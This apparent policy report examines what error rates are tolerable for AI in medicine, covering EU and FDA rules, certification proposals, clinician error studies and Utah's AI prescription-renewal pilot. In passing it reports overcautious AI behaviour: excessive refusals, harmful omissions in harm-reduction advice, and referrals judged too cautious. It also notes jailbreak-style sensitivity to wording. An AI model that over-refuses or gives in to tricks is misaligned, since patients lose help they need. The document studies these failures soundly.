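The hospital could then write a rule like the one for glucose monitors. It might require that the lower confidence bound on the share of doses within 10% of the guide be above 99%, and that no dose in the test be more than double the right one. The rule would also need to limit how often the assistant refers nurses to a pharmacist.

The Concorde method could help the hospital choose a limit for severe errors. If dosing errors now cause one serious injury per 100,000 doses, the hospital could allow the assistant a tenth of that rate and divide it among ten kinds of dangerous error. The limit for each kind would be one per 10 million doses. Showing by testing alone that the assistant meets that limit would take about 30 million error-free doses, so the hospital would need independent safeguards, as aircraft makers do.

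Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose that an authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before testing. Defining that range is straightforward if nurses choose a drug and a patient's weight from a form, but much harder if they type freely. They cite research in which small wording changes switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Their method covers random failures but not deliberate attacks, so a chatbot open to the public would need separate tests for attempts to trick it.

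An answer can also match the agreed truth and still not be what the user needs. The dosing guide may be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, just as a voting machine's definition of a valid mark may exclude a mark that the voter meant as a vote. The hospital could add a question about kidney function to the form, or exclude such patients from the intended use.

Limiting a product to a narrow use can also leave some harms out of its error rate. IDx-DR's trial included 26 people with retinal changes that can be signs of another eye disease, and the system didn't flag 13 of them. The trial didn't count these as errors because the system looks only for diabetic eye disease, but a patient might take its result to mean that her eyes are healthy. The product has to make clear which diseases it doesn't check for.

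Some tasks, such as talking through vague symptoms or drafting a legal argument, lose most of their value when reduced to a fixed set of outputs. For these, an approver can combine a standard in words, like the UK's, with numerical limits on the parts that can be counted. For example, a reviewer can check whether each case cited in a legal argument exists, even though nobody can score every sentence of the argument as right or wrong.

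## Do the rules for AI set a number?

The main rules for AI in Europe and the United States don't give manufacturers a figure to meet, unlike the rules for aircraft and glucose monitors. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system chooses its own figure. The main American framework, from the standards agency NIST, leaves the choice to each organisation. The FDA is still asking how it should judge medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

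### The AI Act and the NIST framework

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medical devices, hiring, policing and the courts. Article 15 requires such a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires its developer to reduce the risks until the remaining ones are "acceptable". Neither article defines these terms with a number.

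However, Article 9 does require the developer to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, suited to the system's intended purpose, and to test against them. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is, so a hospital can compare the declared accuracy with its own limit. But the developer can still pick a lenient threshold or easy test questions, and Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that developers largely certify their own compliance.

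Technical standards could make the thresholds more uniform, but they were behind schedule in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most shop chatbots aren't high-risk, and for them the Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to a machine.

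NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Under the framework, each organisation should decide how much risk it will tolerate, and do so before interpreting any measurements. One hospital could accept an error rate of 1% and another 10%, and both could be following the framework.

### The FDA's discussion paper

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most of them don't use generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on those that do. The paper sets no error rate and is neither guidance nor policy. It contains 26 questions for public comment and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

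The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) describes a November 2024 meeting at which the committee recommended that evaluation before approval cover hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors. The committee didn't propose a maximum for either rate. It recognised that developers might find this evaluation difficult if their device relied on another company's model.

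Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as considering a new approach because the range of possible inputs and outputs is so large that testing a representative sample may be impractical. Even with such a large range, a test of 299 error-free answers supports a 1% error limit however many different questions patients could ask, as long as the test questions are a random sample of the ones they will ask. The greater difficulties are getting such a sample before release and finding dangerous errors that are too rare to appear in it.

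### A grid of autonomy and consequence

The FDA proposes to assess risk on two scales. The first runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act, to advice that does, to actions supervised by a clinician, to fully autonomous actions. The second is how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, gives the agency's examples.

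| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Going to hospital with chest pain, or adjusting a long-acting insulin dose |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its practical effect, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. A device could count as riskier if patients use it, because they are less able to tell when it is wrong. The agency would also consider whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure.

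The grid covers every factor in the earlier formula for expected loss except the error rate. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that greater autonomy makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm, because there is less oversight, and that the other axis measures how severe the harm would be. If the FDA also decided how much expected loss to accept per answer, it could calculate an error limit for any point on the grid.

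Suppose it accepted an average of $1 in harm per answer, and patients acted on half of the wrong answers. If acting on a wrong answer cost $20 for poison ivy and $20,000 for insulin, the error limits would be 10% for poison ivy and 0.01% for insulin. If a nurse checked the insulin advice and caught 80% of the errors, the insulin limit would rise to 0.05%. In this example, the severity of the harm affects the limit far more than supervision does.

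The FDA hasn't taken that step. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't explain how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the regions relate to its three existing classes of medical device. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise classify similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between regions would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. A limit calculated from expected loss would avoid the boundary problem, because a small change in risk would change the limit only slightly.

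### What the FDA would test

The FDA is considering an approach based on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients, and then clinical confirmation under more realistic conditions. Both stages would assess the finished product, not the underlying model. The agency lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, depending on the device's risk and intended use.

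| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Urging care too late, too often or too rarely |
| Staying within its role | Giving in to tricks or drifting off task, but also refusing too much |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Mistakes about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
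| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions, and failure to notice implausible values |
| Communication | Wording that patients can't understand, or that pressures them or invites too much trust |
| Consistency | Different answers when testers repeat or rephrase a question |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some populations, dialects or levels of literacy |
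| Acting as an agent (only for devices that carry out tasks) | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool failures and irreversible steps without a person's approval |

Several of the ten elements would expose fabrication, although none is devoted to it. The list is also broad enough to catch omissions, excessive refusals and uneven performance, all of which a plain accuracy score can hide. But like other benchmark scores, results on the ten elements can't replace an error rate measured in actual use.

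Medical schools don't test students on every possible case, and the FDA reasons that nobody can test a device on every case if it accepts any question. But this comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because passing a broad exam is weaker evidence about untested cases for a machine than for a person, as with driving tests. The Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of general "competency" for a similar reason. It would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform, to show where it is and isn't reliable.

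The FDA would expect developers to fix their methods and pass marks before testing. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. These rules would prevent a company from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but the company could still start with a low one. Lenz criticises the agency for not discussing how developers should choose their pass marks, a question she thinks should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess devices.

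For clinical confirmation, the agency describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation gives the device information from past patients. It is cheap, but a record can't answer a new follow-up question.
2. Shadow deployment runs the device in a working clinic without letting its answers affect care, so it can measure errors on real questions without exposing patients to them.
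3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors. They can answer follow-up questions, but they cover only the cases that someone has scripted.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. A prospective study follows the device's use on new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A prospective study gives the best evidence of the residual error rate because it can show what patients and clinicians do with wrong answers. The FDA wouldn't require one for every device. That is reasonable for a device that gives advice about poison ivy but hard to justify for one that starts stroke treatment on its own.

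### Compared with whom?

The FDA comes closest to setting a limit when it discusses what a device should be compared with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparisons, either with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or with "a median clinician in practice". The device might then have to do at least as well as the panel or clinician on the same task.

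Either would produce a number once someone measured how often the clinicians were wrong, but the two numbers could be far apart. In the earlier example of five clinicians, the limit was 8% for the median clinician and 1.8% for the panel. If the panel also decided which answers were right, its error rate would be zero by definition, and the device would be wrong whenever it disagreed with the panel. The FDA would therefore have to use one group to set the reference answers and another for the device to match. The FDA also leaves open whether to use generalists or specialists.

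According to the law firm WSGR, the agency raises two other comparisons: a clinician with the device against a clinician without it, and the device against the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing at all. Like the earlier "no help" baseline, the second comparison is fair only for patients who lack a doctor. The agency also asks how large these studies should be, but nobody can calculate a sample size until someone has chosen the limit or margin.

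### Less certainty before approval

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Developers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance as patients or models change.

Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of a device, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about versions is sound.

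The trade makes sense for a device that gives poison ivy advice but not for one that gives insulin advice, because insulin errors do far more harm. Suppose the FDA accepted a test of 59 error-free answers instead of 299, which raises the upper confidence bound on the error rate from 1% to 5%. In return, the developer would audit 200 answers a week and raise an alarm at six errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the audit has about a 94% chance of catching the problem in the first week. By then, a device that gives 10,000 answers a week will have given about 500 wrong ones. If half of the patients who get wrong answers act on them, the harm at the costs assumed above would be about $5,000 for poison ivy advice and $5 million for insulin advice.

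It also requires the monitoring to take place. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows evidence gathered after approval to fill some gaps, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Healthcare Dive reports that the industry group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules for AI devices in earlier comments to the FDA, preferring to rely on existing quality requirements. If the agency relaxed its tests before approval and left monitoring to each company's discretion, patients could have less protection at both stages. It would be better for the approval to expire unless the developer submitted the audit results.

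Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that there were more than 500 and that their advice differed widely. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feedback would inform future guidance. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan only in 2021 and to the main guidance years later.

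In the meantime, the agency decides case by case. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025, as a device that talks with patients through a language model but follows a fixed protocol internally. That design makes errors easier to count, just as a dose lookup is easier to test than a general medical chatbot.

### Certifying a failure probability

Levy and Perl propose a more direct solution. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of variations the system must handle, ε. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare the authority's task to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility but doesn't make every driver safe.

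Separating the two stages is the most useful part of the proposal. Engineers can measure a system's failure rate, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. When one company does both, it can present a value judgement as a technical result. Publishing δ would let patients and customers challenge it, and anyone could repeat the test.

The test is less suitable for factual errors because its method, RoMA, was designed for systems that sort inputs into categories. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence score for any wrong category. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

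However, gRoMA uses only inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures whether right answers stay right under small changes. A drug assistant that gets 10% of doses wrong but never changes an answer when a nurse rephrases the question would have a failure probability of zero by this method. The method also needs a confidence score for each possible category, and a chatbot that writes free text doesn't have a fixed list of categories.

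The formal guarantee also depends on the scores following a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often didn't follow one when researchers added random typing errors to text. They suggest narrowing ε to variations for which the curve does fit, but people will still make typing errors. In that experiment, the estimates nonetheless differed from the exact values by at most 0.17 percentage points. An error of that size would matter little for a limit of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of one in a billion in the paper's main example, an automatic braking system.

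That example also mixes its units. The limit is one failure per billion hours of driving, but the test produces a failure probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a system that failed once per billion images would fail about once every 9,000 hours. The example is only an outline, and Levy and Perl leave the certification of a real system to future work.

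A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with an ordinary test on a random sample of real questions, comparing the upper confidence bound on the error rate with the limit. The FDA already uses this approach for glucose monitors, so it doesn't require a new statistical method.

### Numbers, duties and liability

The main argument for a numerical limit is that a test can show whether a product exceeds it. If a developer only has to document its risk assessments, meetings and reviews, it can complete every step and still sell a bad product. A common limit also prevents companies from competing by choosing easier pass marks. It stops developers, hospitals and regulators from each assuming that another has decided what is safe.

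Opponents can reply that one number can't suit every product. A 1% limit would be far too strict for poison ivy advice and far too loose for insulin. Companies could also game a limit that doesn't specify what unit is counted, who grades the answers and where the questions come from. If AI improves quickly, a limit that is demanding when a regulator adopts it may be lax two years later, and companies that already meet it will have little reason to do better.

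Process duties, such as looking for hazards and investigating complaints, work better than numerical limits for errors that nobody thought to count. A developer who had to list the ways its chatbot could injure someone might have caught the missing recall warning in the kettle reply, which a limit on false statements wouldn't have covered. These duties are weakest where the law lets the company decide whether it has done enough.

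Liability is another alternative, and it doesn't require a regulator to know how much harm errors cause. A company that must compensate customers in full has reason to set itself a much stricter limit, as the earlier example of replacing staff with AI showed. Liability can therefore achieve much of what a legal limit would. It fails when victims don't notice the error, can't prove what caused their injury or can't afford to sue. If only one injured patient in ten receives compensation, the company bears about a tenth of the loss.

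Who should pay for errors is also in dispute. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The argument is strong for the device's own error rate, which a doctor can't measure from a handful of patients. It is weaker when a hospital uses the device for something it wasn't approved for, or gives reviewers ten seconds to check each answer. The developer can't prevent either, so the hospital should bear those losses.

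An error limit can also weaken liability. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a benchmark that courts recognise. If meeting the limit protected a developer from claims, a patient injured by one of the permitted errors would get no compensation, and the developer would gain little by reducing errors further. Developers should therefore have to meet the limit to sell a device, but should still be liable for the harm it does.

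The case for a legal limit on error rates is strongest for errors that are severe and easy to count, such as a dose more than double the right one. For vaguer failures, such as a misleading tone, legal duties and liability are more practical. Without waiting for the FDA, a hospital can write its own limit into the purchase contract, along with the unit of measurement, the grader and the number of test cases. The contract can also require the supplier to pay for a new test after every model update.

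## What error rate is tolerable in medicine?

In medicine, AI drafts documents, answers clinicians' questions, advises patients and, in a few places, acts without a clinician's approval. These four uses need different error limits because the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. The table applies a 1% error rate to five tasks, with illustrative figures for how many errors go uncaught and how many of those seriously injure someone.

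| Task | Errors nobody catches | Uncaught errors that cause serious injury | Serious injuries per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a visit note | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Answering a clinician's question | 50% | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Telling a patient whether to seek care | 80% | 1 in 50 | 16 |
| Renewing a blood thinner without a clinician | 100% | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| Renewing allergy tablets without a clinician | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

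The same system could handle both kinds of prescription renewal in the same way, but the harm differs 2,000-fold depending on the drug. A hospital therefore needs a separate error rate limit for each task, and sometimes for each drug.

### How often clinicians are wrong

Estimates of human diagnostic error range from under 1% to over 20%, mostly because researchers count different things. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined reviews of suspicious records, such as those showing unplanned return visits, with reviews of cancer cases and extrapolated the results to all American adults. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2022) based its overall rate on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

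At least three papers estimate diagnostic error rates among hospital patients. Gunderson and colleagues (2020) pooled 22 studies in *Prevalence of harmful diagnostic errors in hospitalised adults*. Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed a sample of general medical patients at one American hospital in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) reviewed records from 29 hospitals in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*. For radiology, Itri and colleagues (2018) give two commonly cited error rates in *Fundamentals of Diagnostic Error in Imaging*.

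| Source | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Adult outpatients with a diagnostic error in a year | 5.1% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | Emergency visits with a diagnostic error | 5.7% |
| Gunderson and colleagues | Hospital patients with a harmful diagnostic error | 0.7% |
| Dalal and colleagues | General medical patients with a harmful diagnostic error | 7.2% |
| Auerbach and colleagues | Patients who died or went to intensive care, with any diagnostic error | 23% |
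| Itri and colleagues | Radiology reports in daily practice | 3–5% |
| Itri and colleagues | Scans that researchers re-read later | About 30% |

The 23% is high partly because the researchers chose patients who had done badly, and errors are more common among them. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was at the time. The 0.7% covers only errors that caused harm, and it depends on what clinicians wrote down. If a doctor never considered the right diagnosis, the record may give a reviewer little reason to suspect an error.

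The two radiology rates differ mainly in their denominators. The 30% comes largely from scans that contain an abnormality, while most scans in daily practice are normal. If 13% of scans are abnormal and radiologists misread 30% of those and none of the others, they misread 3.9% of all scans.

An AI that misses 10% of abnormal scans would therefore look at least twice as bad as radiologists if a hospital compared it with the 3–5% rate. Compared with the 30% rate, it would make a third as many errors. The 30% rate is the right comparison because it is also measured on abnormal scans, but the hospital should still have its own radiologists read the same scans as the AI, since their error rate may differ from the published average.

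### Drafting notes and reports

Doctors' notes contain many mistakes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 23,000 American patients who had read at least one of their visit notes in the past year. Of these patients, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those who did considered it serious, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. Patients can recognise a wrong medical history but may not notice a missing test result.

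In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) checked 217 dictated notes and found errors in 7.4% of the words that speech recognition software produced. The rate fell to 0.4% after a transcriptionist corrected the notes, and to 0.3% in the versions doctors signed. At that final rate, a 300-word note would contain about one wrong word.

*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest comparison between AI and doctors. Physicians judged two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.82. The average potential for harm was low for both, but higher for the AI (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). The researchers used a version of GPT-4,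 so the study is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of how current models would perform.

The AI-written consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged about 0.8 major errors each, counting both fabrications and omissions. A hospital that saw only the fabrication rate, 1.47% per sentence, could think the notes were nearly perfect. But the notes came from many experimental versions of the system, some worse than the earlier versions they replaced, so the average doesn't describe a finished product.

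Other studies give much higher rates on narrower tasks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found fabrication rates of 23–25% when small models summarised reports of procedures to remove clots from stroke patients' brains. Almost 45% of the fabrications concerned which side the blocked vessel was on. The doctor who did the procedure would notice such an error immediately, but a doctor reading the summary a year later might not. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, an older test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found fabrications and omissions, although the average error had little potential for harm.

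Few studies examine how such errors would affect patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only one of the 30 analysed the risks to patient safety, and only two tested a system on data from another institution.

Research on AI-written radiology reports has a similar gap. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies published by 2024, at least nine of which involved no human evaluation. Those studies scored an AI report by how closely its wording or list of findings matched the original report. Such a score can't show how many reports contain a dangerous error, and it penalises the AI for correcting a radiologist's mistake. In one of the studies that did use human evaluation, people preferred the AI's report to the original 40.5% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure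 how often the AI's reports contained errors either.

### Answering clinicians

The best evidence on advice to clinicians is the NOHARM benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that all three rated 9 counts as a severe omission, and recommending one that all three rated 1 counts as a severe error of commission.

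The best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst. Medical products that search the literature before answering did better than general models. Every model did worse when the researchers changed case details that shouldn't have affected the advice.

The benchmark behind these rates has 1,100 test items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the original 100 cases, and results on items from the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). By the design-effect formula given earlier for clustered claims, the items contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. With so few, a measured rate of 2.9% is compatible with a true rate of 6% or 7%.

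The rates also measure what would happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly. The automatic grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. But a doctor who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer is less likely to notice what is missing.

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of how AI changes doctors' advice, with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The graders combined errors and omissions into one score, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Adding all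 of its suggestions to their plans would have earned them a higher score than either they or the AI achieved.

For this task, a limit on the AI's error rate matters less than whether doctors give better advice with the AI than without it. The study supports using AI for difficult outpatient questions when no specialist is available. It doesn't report the share of the physicians' plans that could have caused severe harm, so the 2.9% can't be compared with a human rate. A hospital should measure that share for its own doctors, with and without the AI, and reject any tool that raises it, even if the average score improves.

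Urgent decisions leave less room for error. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, several models working together on stroke treatment advice had an average fabrication rate of 20.6% and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 33.6% and 38.5% for one model working alone. Even the lower rates would be unacceptable in a tool that doctors consult when they have only minutes to decide.

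### Advising patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital. The chatbot can err by telling someone with an emergency to wait (under-triage) or by sending someone with a minor problem to hospital (over-triage). Adding the two together gives a misleading error rate. Suppose 10,000 people ask for advice and 200 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that misses 10% of the emergencies and sends 10% of the others to hospital is wrong 1,000 times, a rate of 10%. A chatbot that tells everyone to stay at home misses all 200 emergencies, but its error rate is only 2%.

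Under-triage therefore needs its own limit, measured as a share of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health product 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The product under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes, but for some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. It also overstated the urgency of many minor problems. The test used written scenarios rather than real conversations, and the result applies to the product as it was in early 2026.

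Models can perform worse in conversations with real users than when tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and others didn't follow correct suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer can't show that by testing the model alone.

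Unsafe content is a separate problem from wrong triage. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. Those models are now old, but at a 5% rate, a service that answers a million questions a month would give 50,000 unsafe answers.

Caution can also do harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 across ten emergency scenarios but 1.8 across nine about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), including a 4, the worst possible score, on one of them. Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7 on the same two groups. A safety test with only emergencies would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

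### Acting alone

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The state waived some of its rules for the pilot, which covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. The AI checks the patient's identity and a record of past prescriptions, asks about side effects and other drugs, and then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

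The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company reduces human checks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription. For the next 1,000 patients, they still review every decision, but afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't specify what result would allow the next phase. When 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that the company must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but gave no figure.

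Even error-free results would support only modest claims about the error rate. By the rule of three, reviewers who found no errors in 250 cases could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.2%, and with 1,250 cases they could be 95% confident that it was below 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. If that means 100 reviews instead of 1,000, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above 3%.

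In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of all requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Overall, the AI recommended renewals that neither physician approved in about 2% of requests, and physicians considered it too cautious in about 9%.

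The disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. After about three months, Utah reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that the company had rated every disagreement from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The state's later presentation, *Healthcare AI*, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state hasn't rushed the pilot, which was still in its first phase after seven months.

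However, agreement with a physician is a poor substitute for an error rate. The reviewers work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. More importantly, the reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the physician can both approve the wrong drug, and the result will count as agreement. The state should have physicians check a random sample of renewals against the patients' full medical records.

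Utah has considered requiring access to a patient's medical records for every prescription renewal. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says a record of past prescriptions can lack information such as recent blood tests, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. But it recommends only encouraging patients to share their medical records, because clinicians often renew prescriptions without much individual review and many adults in the state have no regular doctor.

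Ordinary practice is a reasonable human baseline, but nobody has measured it. According to the memorandum, there are few national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, and missing records matter most in long-term illness. To use ordinary practice as the standard, the state would have to send the same requests to ordinary clinics and count how many they wrongly renew.

The memorandum treats riskier drugs more strictly. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and screening patients for bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposes deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice, and lifting a damages cap that could be as low as $200. Without these changes, the company would have had little financial reason to set a strict limit on errors.

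Utah's decision will affect more than one company. By October, the state's pilots also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), and the state's presentation mentions about 40 further proposals. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. A published error limit would let the licensing board and the public judge whether Doctronic should do so.

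### A limit for drafting visit notes

Consider a hospital that wants AI to draft visit notes for doctors to check and sign. The unit is a note with at least one major error, meaning a false statement or omission that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The limit depends on three assumptions:

1. Major errors appear in 4% of the notes that doctors write themselves. The hospital should measure this, but Bell and colleagues' survey suggests a similar figure. If each patient had read two notes, about 4.5% of notes would contain a mistake that the patient considered serious.
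2. Signed notes should be no worse than they are now, so at most 4% may contain a major error after review.
3. Doctors catch half of the major errors in drafts, as measured with planted errors.

The AI may then make a major error in up to 8% of drafts. If the hospital hasn't measured how many errors its doctors catch, the limit is 4%. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 8%, the hospital could test 200 drafts and allow a major error in at most nine.

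A hospital shouldn't count the savings from AI drafts when it sets its error limit, because it would keep the savings while its patients bore the extra errors. Counting them would loosen the limit. If a draft saves $10 of a doctor's time and an uncaught major error costs $250 on average, the break-even rate after review would be 4% plus 10/250, or 8%.

Drugs, doses and allergies need a stricter limit, because one wrong entry can lead to a serious injury years later. Verifying a limit of 0.5% would take 598 error-free notes. Software can do much of that checking by comparing each draft with the hospital's pharmacy records.

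### A limit for renewing a blood thinner

Apixaban, one of the drugs in the Utah pilot, prevents strokes but can cause severe bleeding. Here the unit is a renewal that a physician with the full medical record would have refused or changed. All of the assumptions are illustrative:

1. For one patient in ten, the AI prevents a week without the drug.
2. A week without it adds a 1 in 1,500 risk of a stroke.
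3. One wrong renewal in 50 leads to a serious bleed.
4. A serious bleed is as bad as a stroke.
5. Nobody catches a wrong renewal before the patient takes the drug.

The AI then prevents one stroke per 15,000 renewals. It breaks even if it also causes one serious bleed per 15,000 renewals, which would take 50 errors, an error rate of 0.33%. A sensible limit is lower, because the patients who bleed aren't the ones whose strokes the AI prevents, and because any of the assumptions could be wrong. At a limit of 0.1%, 150,000 renewals would prevent ten strokes and cause three serious bleeds.

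The result depends most on the first assumption. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days for most drugs without a doctor's approval. If only one patient in 50 would have gone without apixaban, the break-even rate falls to 0.07%, and a system that just met the 0.1% limit would do more harm than good.

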